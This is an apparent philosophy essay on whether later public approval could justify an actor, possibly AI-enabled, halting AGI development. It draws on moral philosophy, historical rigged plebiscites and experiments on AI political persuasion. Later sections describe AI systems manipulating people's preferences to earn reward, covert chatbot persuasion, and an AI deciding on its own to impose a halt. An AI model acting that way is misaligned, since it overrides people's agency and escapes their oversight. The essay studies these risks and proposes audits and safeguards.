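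A needless halt would be open to the same objection. People born under it might live to 80 and sincerely waive any complaint, while the people who would have lived for centuries with AGI's help would never exist and so could not complain. Parfit holds that if equal numbers of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He thinks this objection is as strong as if the same people were worse off. Others think an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Even on their view, a needless halt could wrong people already alive, such as the sick man.

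In the energy essay, Parfit considers a defence that an actor might borrow. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without her consent to save her sight, even if this scars her face, because he knows the operation is not worse for her. Similarly, we cannot consult future people, and a policy that brings them into existence is not worse for them if their lives are worth living. Parfit replies that the surgeon gives his patient a benefit that makes up for the scar, whereas it is unclear whether being brought into existence is a benefit. Policymakers could also have chosen a different policy, under which different people would have lived without the harm. The defence also would not cover people alive at the time of a halt, most of whom an actor could have consulted.

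### Predictable gladness

People already alive when the halt began would not owe their existence to it, but they could come to love someone who did. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers a 14-year-old who reasons that if she conceives a child now, she will be glad she did, so she should. Harman accepts the prediction and thinks the girl's later gladness would be entirely reasonable. That gladness would be reasonable because she would love her child, but before she conceives there is no child to love. If she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited.

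Suppose an engineer loses her job in a halt, retrains as a teacher, meets a colleague and has a daughter with him. She is glad the halt happened because she would not want a past without her daughter. People form new attachments after almost any upheaval, so an actor could have predicted this sort of gladness with great confidence, but it is no reason to cause an upheaval.

Asking people how strongly they approve would not help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if Mary had the child, she would be more intensely glad of it than she would have been of deciding not to, because her love for the child would be stronger than her relief at a prudent decision.

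Gladness can still be good evidence when it has the right cause. Harman knows that if she works on her paper instead of going to the cinema, she will be glad tomorrow because it was the better way to spend the evening. A physicist might examine the systems that the actor disabled, find that they would have killed everyone, and be glad of the halt for that reason. Her gladness supports the halt in a way that the engineer's doesn't, so a pollster should ask people why they approve.

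In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) is more suspicious of such reasoning when one person decides for another. She cites a French clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father had limited what his son could become, and people often learn to prefer the options they have left. Howard therefore thinks a parent should compare the attitudes the child would have in each possible future, not just in the one the parent favours.

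This is good advice for parents, but it works less well for deciding whether to halt AGI development. If AGI succeeded, people would probably be glad that nobody had stopped it, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left whose attitudes could be compared. Whoever was deciding would still have to judge how likely each outcome was.

In another of Howard's examples, a father gambles his daughter's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. Like the man whose attackers made him miss a doomed plane, the daughter can be happy with the result without endorsing the decision behind it. Later generations could feel the same way about an actor that halted AGI on flimsy evidence and turned out to be right.

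### Affirming what one depends on

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks that people's attachments can leave them unable to regret a wrong. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace 2016) summarises his 2013 book on the subject. In his sense, to affirm something is to prefer that it had not been otherwise. He argues that a person who affirms the people and projects she loves is committed to affirming whatever was historically necessary for them. A young mother who loves her child therefore cannot wholly regret having conceived so early, even though the decision was wrong.

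Wallace denies that her inability to regret the decision justifies it. He says the same about Bernard Williams's imagined painter, modelled on Gauguin, who abandons his family and becomes a great artist. As Wallace reads Williams, the painter's later inability to regret leaving justifies the decision after the fact. Wallace thinks the decision remains as wrong as it was when he left.

Wallace extends this commitment beyond people's own decisions. He concludes that, for all we know, loving the people in our lives commits us to affirming past atrocities without which they would not exist. *The View from Here*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that he gives this step surprisingly little defence. A man whose grandparents met in a refugee camp might love his family and still wish there had been no war. Wallace would say that the man cannot consistently hold both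 attitudes.

If Wallace is right, later generations who love their lives could not wholly regret a halt, however wrong it was, so their lack of regret would show very little about whether it was justified. If he is wrong, they could be glad to exist and still wish nobody had imposed it. The reviewer also complains that Wallace neglects what people can do now to repair past injustices. People who owed their lives to a halt could still compensate the families of technicians it had killed, or vote to lift it.

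### What later approval can show

Gunderson, writing about heritable genetic changes, argues that people who do not yet exist cannot consent to anything now, and that it makes no sense to complain that they have not. He thinks it would be absurd to let a child be born with Tay-Sachs disease because she had not agreed to the treatment that would prevent it. By the same argument, a critic cannot object to a halt on the ground that unborn people have not agreed to it.

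Gunderson doesn't think hypothetical consent can replace the actual consent that future people are unable to give. A doctor may know what an unconscious patient valued before her accident, but people born in the distant future have no earlier wishes to consult, and their values may be very different from ours. He would instead protect their moral agency, meaning their ability to weigh moral reasons and act on them. This counts in favour of a genetic change that helped people control violent urges, and against one that deadened their empathy.

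An actor that followed this advice would preserve an honest record of its reasons for the halt, leave people free to dispute those reasons, and make sure they could end the halt if they were not convinced.

If people living a century after a halt approve of it, their approval can show that they find their lives worth living. This matters because one of the main fears about a halt is that whoever imposes it will become a tyrant, and people who felt free to answer would be unlikely to approve of a halt that had made their lives miserable. But they cannot speak for someone who was sick when the halt began and might have refused it.

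## Approval produced by the winner

Later approval of a halt means less if the actor that imposed it also runs the schools, the newspapers and the police. Critics of conquerors and dictators have often made this complaint, which amounts to a short argument:

1. People's approval supports a power only if they would approve without that power's influence.
2. Victors influence whether people approve of them.
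3. Therefore, people's approval of a victor does not support it.

As it stands, the argument proves too much. A victor may influence people who would have approved anyway. The first premise also rules out innocent influence, such as when a council wins people over by building a tram line they enjoy using.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a narrower premise, which he called the critical theory principle. It holds that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that power produced their acceptance. A lack of complaints therefore proves little, because people "can be drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise", as *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015) quotes him. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle conflicts with Williams's aim of deriving political standards from practices inherent in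 political life. This conflict is a problem for Williams's wider theory, but someone who doesn't hold that theory can still accept the principle.

Ordinary education is a harder test of the principle. The state forces children to go to school, and most of them grow up to approve of compulsory schooling. Read strictly, the principle would disregard their approval. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. A woman who learned her multiplication tables only because the law required her to attend school has no reason to doubt them, since she can check them by counting. But if she believes that a halt saved humanity, and then learns that the actor wrote her history textbook and jailed a historian who disagreed, she has good reason to doubt what she was taught.

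Williams's question doesn't settle every case, because a thorough enough upbringing might leave her unmoved by the discovery. Chwang's remarks on brainwashing have a similar limitation. A more useful question is whether she could have learned the case against the halt and safely said she agreed with it. Her approval supports the actor to the extent that she could, so the objection is a matter of degree.

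### Counting, news and fear

Victors can produce approval by changing whose answers count, what people know, what happens to dissenters, or what people want. Each method needs a different safeguard. A secret ballot, for example, protects dissenters but doesn't inform voters who have read only the victor's newspapers.

Napoleon Bonaparte took power in a coup in November 1799 and then asked French men to approve a constitution that made him First Consul. The government announced 3,011,007 votes in favour and 1,562 against. In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois showed from the archives that only about 1.55 million had voted in favour, less than a quarter of the electorate. Napoleon's brother Lucien, the interior minister, had roughly doubled the total. The historian Malcolm Crook thinks most Frenchmen were still reserving judgement, so Lucien had counted men who stayed at home as supporters.

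A vote in 1802 on making Napoleon consul for life was more genuine, according to Crook. By then Napoleon had won a major battle, harshly suppressed banditry and made peace with the Catholic Church. Some people approved because he had given them what they wanted, which is no reason to discount their approval.

A victor can also remove opponents from the count. German troops entered Austria in March 1938, and the Nazi government declared the two countries united before holding a plebiscite on the union in April. It barred some 360,000 people from voting, mainly Jews and political opponents, and announced that 99.7% of Austrian voters had approved. Even if all of those barred had voted no, approval would have been about 92%, so their exclusion cannot explain most of the apparent unanimity. The exile of the American Loyalists likewise changed the balance of opinion only slightly.

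Control of the news can affect far more people. In December 1851 Napoleon's nephew Louis-Napoleon, the elected president of France, dissolved the National Assembly by force. Less than three weeks later he asked voters to keep him in power and let him write a new constitution. By then most opposition newspapers had disappeared, and the government was subsidising the rest from secret funds. Almost 7.5 million men voted yes and about 640,000 voted no. Louis-Napoleon announced that more than seven million votes had "absolved" him.

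A victor who controls the news can also invent the emergency that justifies what he did. After a bomb nearly killed Napoleon in December 1800, he had about a hundred Jacobins (radical republicans) deported without trial, although it soon emerged that royalists had planted the bomb. Velley (2019), in *Une constitution trop « vivante » ?*, explains that the constitution gave the government ten days to release suspected conspirators or hand them over to the courts. But the Senate declared the deportations constitutional the day after Napoleon's government ordered them. It claimed that the constitution did not address the matter and that only the Senate could express the people's will. Two leaders of the 1799 coup had helped to choose most of the senators.

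Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, Hitler's government had at least 85 people killed, among them Ernst Röhm, leader of the Nazi storm troopers, and several conservative critics. On 3 July the cabinet issued a one-article law declaring these measures lawful as the state's defence against treason. Parliament had given the cabinet power to legislate the year before, so the people responsible for the killings could approve them on everybody's behalf without a vote in parliament. The law also gave the public an official account of what had happened, and Germans had little chance to read any other. Seven weeks later, about 90% of voters agreed to let Hitler take over the president's powers.

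Fear affects what people say even when they know the facts. In 1800 voters had to sign their names in open registers, which helps explain why so few voted no. Louis-Napoleon planned to use registers too, but switched to a secret ballot after advisers warned him that the pressure would be too obvious. But a third of the country was still under martial law, and ballots printed with "no" were scarce.

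The armed forces had voted in signed registers before Louis-Napoleon changed the rules. Yet 11% of soldiers and 24% of sailors voted no, compared with 8% of voters overall, so open voting does not always silence people. How much it frightens them presumably depends on what they expect the victor to do with their names. Louis-Napoleon had the registers burned. Austrians in 1938 had more to fear, because the police had already arrested thousands of people and many voters filled in their ballots in front of officials.

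It is hard to tell how many of those who voted yes in 1851 would have done so freely. Victor Hugo wrote that Louis-Napoleon had stolen everybody's vote. The novelist George Sand, who was no admirer of the coup, replied to such claims in an 1852 letter. She granted that there had been much terror and slander, but thought the people would have voted the same way without it. She had some evidence, since Louis-Napoleon had won the presidency by a landslide in 1848, before he controlled the government. But he received about two million more votes in 1851 than in 1848, and voters who had wanted him as president did not necessarily want him to overthrow the constitution.

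### The fox and the grapes

Influence over what people want is especially hard to detect, because the people affected can answer a pollster honestly. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster called a preference adaptive if it changes because an option is out of reach. He used the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) makes this definition more precise. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she realises that she lacks the talent to compose great music, she takes up philosophy. Her ranking has not changed, so her preference for philosophy over law is not adaptive. Her preference for philosophy would be adaptive only if she persuaded herself that she would choose it even if she could be a great composer.

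The same distinction applies to an engineer who becomes a teacher after a halt closes her laboratory. If she merely prefers teaching to unemployment, her choice does not count in favour of the halt. Enoch argues that a person who picks the best of several bad options consents to that option over the others, but not to having only those options. If the engineer comes to believe that she would not reopen her laboratory even if she could, she may sincerely approve of the halt, and then it matters how she came to believe this.

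Enoch thinks that adaptive preferences often rest on the wrong kind of reason. The fox stops wanting the grapes because wanting them is painful, not because he has learned anything about how they taste. This is like believing that the number of stars is even because a friend paid you to believe it. But Enoch doesn't think such preferences are any less a person's own. If the would-be composer talks herself out of music and then gives away her instruments, the people who take them aren't stealing.

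Enoch thinks consent may lose its usual moral force when injustice has shaped the preference behind it. He describes a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may endorse this arrangement wholeheartedly, but a social order that wrongs her has taught her to want it, so Enoch thinks her choice is not fully autonomous. A musician's consent to giving away her instruments might be defective in the same way if somebody had lied to her about her talent.

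An injustice undermines a preference's autonomy only if it also shapes the preference in the right way. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with little except a piano, and the man comes to love playing it. Enoch thinks this love is the man's own, although he admits he cannot say exactly what distinguishes such cases. He also thinks a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in causing it. A preference that would have formed anyway may still be autonomous. By this standard, Sand's claim that voters would have supported Louis-Napoleon without the terror would count in his favour.

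Enoch says that an injustice still counts when stronger considerations outweigh it, so a defender of a halt can't show that no injustice shaped people's approval just by arguing that the halt was justified. A defender who appeals to people's later consent also usually concedes that the halt would have wronged them without it, which gives critics a reason to examine how the halt shaped their approval. Some preferences people form under a halt could still resemble the kidnapped man's love of the piano. The engineer may discover a love of teaching that is her own, but loving teaching doesn't mean she approves of the halt.

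Enoch allows that people can make a preference their own by endorsing it later. He suggests that they may first have to understand how injustice shaped it, and that the endorsement should not result from further injustice. An engineer could do this only if the actor had not destroyed its files. She could then read them, recognise that she had talked herself out of wanting her laboratory back, and still conclude that the halt was right.

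Enoch also does not conclude that other people may simply overrule someone whose preferences are not autonomous. The hungry woman still has a claim to make her own decisions, and interfering could easily make her life worse. Likewise, if most people vote to keep a halt, a critic who thinks the actor shaped their wishes has grounds to question what the vote proves, but not to ignore the vote.

### Approval without persuasion

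People may also become more favourable to a change just because it has taken effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin 2018) reports three field studies, one with its plan registered in advance, of attitudes before and after a change that people knew was coming. In these studies, San Franciscans rationalized a ban on plastic water bottles once it came into force, and people in Ontario did the same with new limits on smoking.

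The third study concerned Donald Trump's first inauguration. Laurin questioned 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January, and in the three days after Trump took office. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that after the inauguration, nearly twice as many participants had become more favourable to Trump as had become less favourable. Opinions of him also improved among participants who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration and said they had learned nothing new about him.

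In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin says that we "find ways of twisting our perceptions" to feel better about what has happened. Kay, Jiminez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, had already argued that people come to see an event as more desirable when they think it is more likely. They drew partly on Elster. Their title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and adds a person who decides that the lemon he is stuck with is sweet.

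"Nearly twice as likely" describes how many people moved in each direction, but not how far. A woman who detested Trump in January and only disliked him a week later would count as more favourable. Everyone in the study lived through the same inauguration, so other events that week could have contributed. Laurin found the pattern in three different settings, which makes a coincidence less likely, but none of her studies exactly repeated another.

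The effect also seems to vary by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court protected them in *Roe v. Wade*, but the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less.

If the effect extends to a halt, even an actor that censored nobody and gave up power the next day would gain some approval just by succeeding. A few extra percentage points would matter if 52% of people approved, but hardly at all if 90% did. But Laurin's participants knew the change was coming, and people might react differently to a surprise halt. A pollster could measure the shift by asking the same people before and after, but could ask about a secret halt beforehand only as a hypothetical.

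### Victors whom people rejected

Victors cannot always produce the approval they want, since some lose it. In May 1870, 83% of French voters approved the reformed constitution of Louis-Napoleon, by then Emperor Napoleon III. Four months later the Prussians captured him in battle and crowds in Paris welcomed a republic. The voters may have been sincere in May, because his defeat gave them a good reason to change their minds.

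Later rejection deserves as much scrutiny as approval, because new victors can influence opinion too. Austria's new government declared the union with Germany void in April 1945, while Soviet troops were in Vienna. Its members had good reason to call the union a crime, but they also had a strong interest in presenting Austria as Hitler's victim.

Both rejections followed defeat by a foreign army, but Chileans rejected their ruler without such a defeat. In 1980 General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship held a plebiscite without electoral rolls and reported that 67% had approved its constitution. In 1988 it asked voters to give him eight more years, and he lost by 56% to 44%. The second vote had electoral rolls, the opposition had fifteen minutes of television each night, and its volunteers kept their own count of the votes. The head of the air force publicly acknowledged the result on the night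 of the vote.

These arrangements made it harder to invent voters, hide the opposition's case or punish people for their answers. Pinochet had had fifteen years to shape what Chileans wanted, and most voters still voted against him. His 44% in 1988 is better evidence of real support than his 67% in 1980, because people had a fairer chance to say no.

Surviving records and witnesses can also expose a victor, though often too late to remove him. Langlois could correct the figures for 1800 because the original returns had survived for 172 years. In 1957 a Munich court convicted two former SS officers for their part in the killings of 1934, although a law had declared the killings legal.

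A worldwide halt might leave no foreign power strong enough to defeat the actor. But an actor can disable data centres without taking over newspapers, courts or elections. If the actor left those alone and published its evidence, it would have less influence over opinion than Pinochet had, and dismissing people's approval merely because the actor had won would be unfair.

Chileans could remove Pinochet by voting no, and he left office in 1990. People who could not end a halt, by contrast, would have less reason to study the arguments against it and more reason to decide that what it denied them was not worth having. An actor that used AI to persuade voters one by one might determine how most of them voted, even with a secret ballot and a free press.

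## Approval after a decisive action by AI

An actor that halted AGI development might be able to talk to every voter. Napoleon's officials could invent votes and close newspapers, but they could not do that. In Yudkowsky's version of the pivotal act, the actor uses an AGI to stop everyone else from building one, so it would have the most capable AI in the world. It could use that AI to offer each citizen a private conversation about why the halt was necessary, and because of the halt, its rivals would have no AI equally good at arguing the other side.

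### What AI conversations do to opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

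The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first. About 30% of that model's factual claims would be inaccurate. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested AI persuasion in presidential elections in the United States and Poland, a Canadian federal election, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the three elections, participants had a short dialogue with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. This changed their preferences more than video adverts usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects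 might not carry over to real politics, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with laypeople, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from speed, since its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. They questioned 2,782 participants again after a median of ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and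 the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

These participants had signed up for a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that participants had not asked for. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that another group had at the end.

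The covert arguments changed support for the government paying everyone $1,500 a month by one percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points. The researchers had added features that steered users towards economics, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the arguments. The covert group was slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

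None of this amounts to control over a whole public. If 40% of voters wanted to continue a halt and the American results carried over, covert persuasion would raise support to 41%, and an open conversation with every voter would raise it to 61%. Support of 61% would win a referendum, but the actor would have to get every voter to sit through the conversation shortly before the vote, because most of the effect would fade within a year. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so people who had lived under a halt for years might be harder to persuade.

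A winner would have some advantages that the researchers lacked. Participants who distrusted the new chatbot could return to another company's, which would be impossible if the winner ran the only advanced AI. Velez and colleagues changed only their chatbot's instructions, whereas a winner could also train a model to persuade or have it write the news. No experiment has followed a child who grows up asking the same AI about history. More computing power for training might matter less on its own, since Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a hundredfold increase would add only about three points. The experiments don't rule out that a winner with powerful AI manufactured its approval, but they don't justify assuming that it must have.

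### Judging an act by preferences it changed

An AI might also shape people's approval without anyone intending it to. Developers often train AI with rewards, numerical scores that the system learns to maximise, and many of these scores depend on what people say they like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the AI can change what people like.

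In their model, an action *a* that turns situation *s* into *s′* earns a reward R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), where θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Since the AI's actions can change θ, an instruction to maximise total reward is incomplete until somebody specifies which θ to use when scoring each action.

In their example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would currently give being shown them a score of −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would give the same action +100. Suppose doing nothing scores zero and the AI has three days.

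| Who scores the three days | Showing conspiracy theories every day | Doing nothing | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 | Convert him |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | 0 | Convert him |

The last row corresponds to the instruction "maximise later approval", which Carroll and colleagues describe as "carte blanche" for influence. An AI told to maximise people's approval of a halt ten years after it happened could raise its score by running the halt well or by changing what people wanted, and would have no reason under this instruction to prefer the first. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this rule, because people rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a better rating by flattering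 the rater or hiding information.

Using Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it would favour whatever he believed at the start. If he had been a conspiracy theorist then, by that standard the AI should keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Similarly, always judging a halt by what people wanted on the night it began would ignore anything they learned afterwards.

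Another standard is what Bob would have wanted if the AI had left him alone, but then the AI would get no credit for helping him think better. A stricter rule would let the AI act only if every version of Bob it could bring about preferred the result to inaction. In this example, the AI could do nothing. Under the same rule, an engineer's present opposition would block a halt, even if she would later be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules, including one that, like coherent extrapolated volition, treats a single set of preferences as the correct one. They concluded that each rule either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

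The numbers could also be the same whether the AI's influence was good or bad. If the AI were giving Bob mathematics lessons that he hated at first and later loved, the table would be identical, but most people would say he had a good teacher. Somebody therefore has to judge how the AI changed his mind, not just whether he now approves. An actor could at least avoid the worst incentive by measuring approval of a halt without using the result to train or reward its AI.

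### Persuading the world honestly

Some participants in the pivotal-act debate have hoped that persuasion could make force unnecessary. In one proposal, developers with a long enough lead would build an aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the goals people intend, and the AI would persuade the world to step back from the danger without deceiving or manipulating anyone. If this worked in advance, laboratories and governments could stop voluntarily, and nobody would need to impose a halt. If the AI began persuading people only after a halt, it could at most win their approval of what had already been done.

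Being honest might not make such an AI much less persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, false claims did not make a model more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims it made. So a ban on lying would also hardly limit what AI could talk people into. An AI can mislead people with true statements by leaving out the reasons against the halt. Listeners may not notice false statements either. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think that it had lied.

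A better test is whether the persuasion would have failed if the halt had been a mistake. Suppose the AI gives a physicist the code of the systems it disabled and lets her run her own experiments. She will be convinced only if the results support the halt. A tired man who hears 37 favourable claims in fifteen minutes, about the average for an unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments, might be convinced whether or not the halt was right. Persuasion comes closer to manufacturing approval the less its success depends on whether the halt was right.

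Ordinary politicians would often fail this test too, since a good speech can win support for a bad policy. But their opponents can respond, and voters usually have weeks to compare the arguments. An actor could partly restore these conditions by slowing its AI to human speed and having it argue against the halt for anyone who asked.

AI developers' published rules offer some protection against this kind of manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, organises it around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that followed this rule would help a citizen examine the case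 against a halt.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI rejects a future in which a few people control AI or take most of its benefits. It adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should "pursue autonomously". By that standard, a model should not decide on its own to impose a halt, however beneficial it expected the halt to be.

But OpenAI writes these rules and can change them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the October revision left the document similar in substance, though a later one might not. The rules therefore protect better against a customer who wants help seizing power than against OpenAI itself or a government that had taken over its systems.

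### The catastrophe that nobody saw

If an engineer demolishes a dam because she thinks it is about to burst, investigators can look for cracks in the rubble, but after a successful halt to AGI development they would have no AGI to examine. Ten years later, people would be alive whether the danger had been real or imaginary, and the catastrophe that would have most clearly proved the actor right would not have happened.

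Some evidence would survive. Researchers could study the disabled systems, experiment on smaller models, and check the AI's calculations for mistakes. They might find that it had misread a test result, or that the laboratories had ignored clear warnings. But they would still have to guess how a more capable system would have behaved, and voters would have to decide which researchers to believe.

An observer who wants to learn from a vote on the halt therefore has to ask how likely approval would have been if the halt had been a mistake. Let J mean that the halt was justified, and A that a majority approves of it. Bayes' rule gives

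P(J | A) = P(A | J) × P(J) ÷ [P(A | J) × P(J) + P(A | not J) × P(not J)].

Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the halt was justified. If approval is 80% likely after a justified halt and 20% likely after an unjustified one, approval raises her confidence to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. If the victor's influence makes those figures 95% and 90%, approval raises her confidence only to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%.

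| Conditions of the vote | Chance of approval if justified | Chance of approval if unjustified | Confidence after approval | Confidence after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters are free and well informed | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Voters are free but have little evidence about the danger | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| The victor shapes opinion | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

The middle row shows the effect of the missing evidence alone. Nobody has manipulated the voters, but their approval is still a nearly worthless guide because they can hardly tell a necessary halt from a needless one.

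In the last row, disapproval is more informative than approval. If an AI loses a vote it had every means of winning, people have some reason to doubt it. Disapproval is twice as likely after an unjustified halt as after a justified one (10% against 5%), so it lowers the observer's confidence that the halt was justified to about 33%.

Holding more votes would not help the victor much. It would take 26 independent approvals of the kind in the last row to match one from free and well-informed voters, and repeated votes by people who get their news from the same AI are not independent.

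An observer often will not know whether the victor shaped opinion. If she thinks the first and last rows are equally likely to apply, approval raises her confidence to about 61%. An actor whose halt was justified would therefore benefit from letting outsiders check that it had not shaped opinion.

### Making approval informative

Voters need sources of information that the actor doesn't control. Journalists and scientists would need to be free to read the actor's files, examine the disabled systems and publish what they found. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits of chatbots, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for a shift towards the actor's view. This would catch a shift more easily than a slant that had been there from the beginning.

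People must also be able to disagree safely, and a secret ballot may no longer ensure this. If the actor's AI talks to most citizens, it could learn how they intend to vote long before the ballot. The actor would have to show that it kept no record of political conversations, or let another organisation run the service.

Somebody other than the actor should set the poll's date and question before the halt begins, or as soon as possible afterwards. Otherwise the actor could hold five polls and publish only the best result. If an unjustified halt has a 20% chance of approval in each poll, independently of the others, it has a 67% chance of approval in at least one. A justified halt with an 80% chance in each poll is almost certain to be approved in at least one. An undecided observer who hears of a single favourable poll, and knows how the actor chose it, should be only about 60% confident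 that the halt was justified.

A fixed date for the vote would let the actor concentrate its persuasion in the final days. A second vote a year later, with no AI campaigning before it, would show how much of the support had lasted. Support would also depend on the alternative, as it did in the American polls on a ban, so a question that offered only a halt or an unrestrained race would favour the actor.

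Finally, a vote against the halt should end it. Before the vote, the actor could give an independent body the means to restart development, including chips, research records and the authority to reopen laboratories. Its willingness to do so would be evidence for its case, since an actor that knew its case was weak would have more reason to avoid a vote it could lose.

An actor with a strong case might refuse too, because if the danger is real, one mistaken vote could kill everyone. That is a serious reason for caution, but refusing makes the public's approval much less informative. As a compromise, a "no" vote could reopen research in stages, under inspectors who could stop a dangerous experiment but could not restore the general halt without another vote. If the halt expired unless voters renewed it, the actor could not prolong it by postponing the vote.
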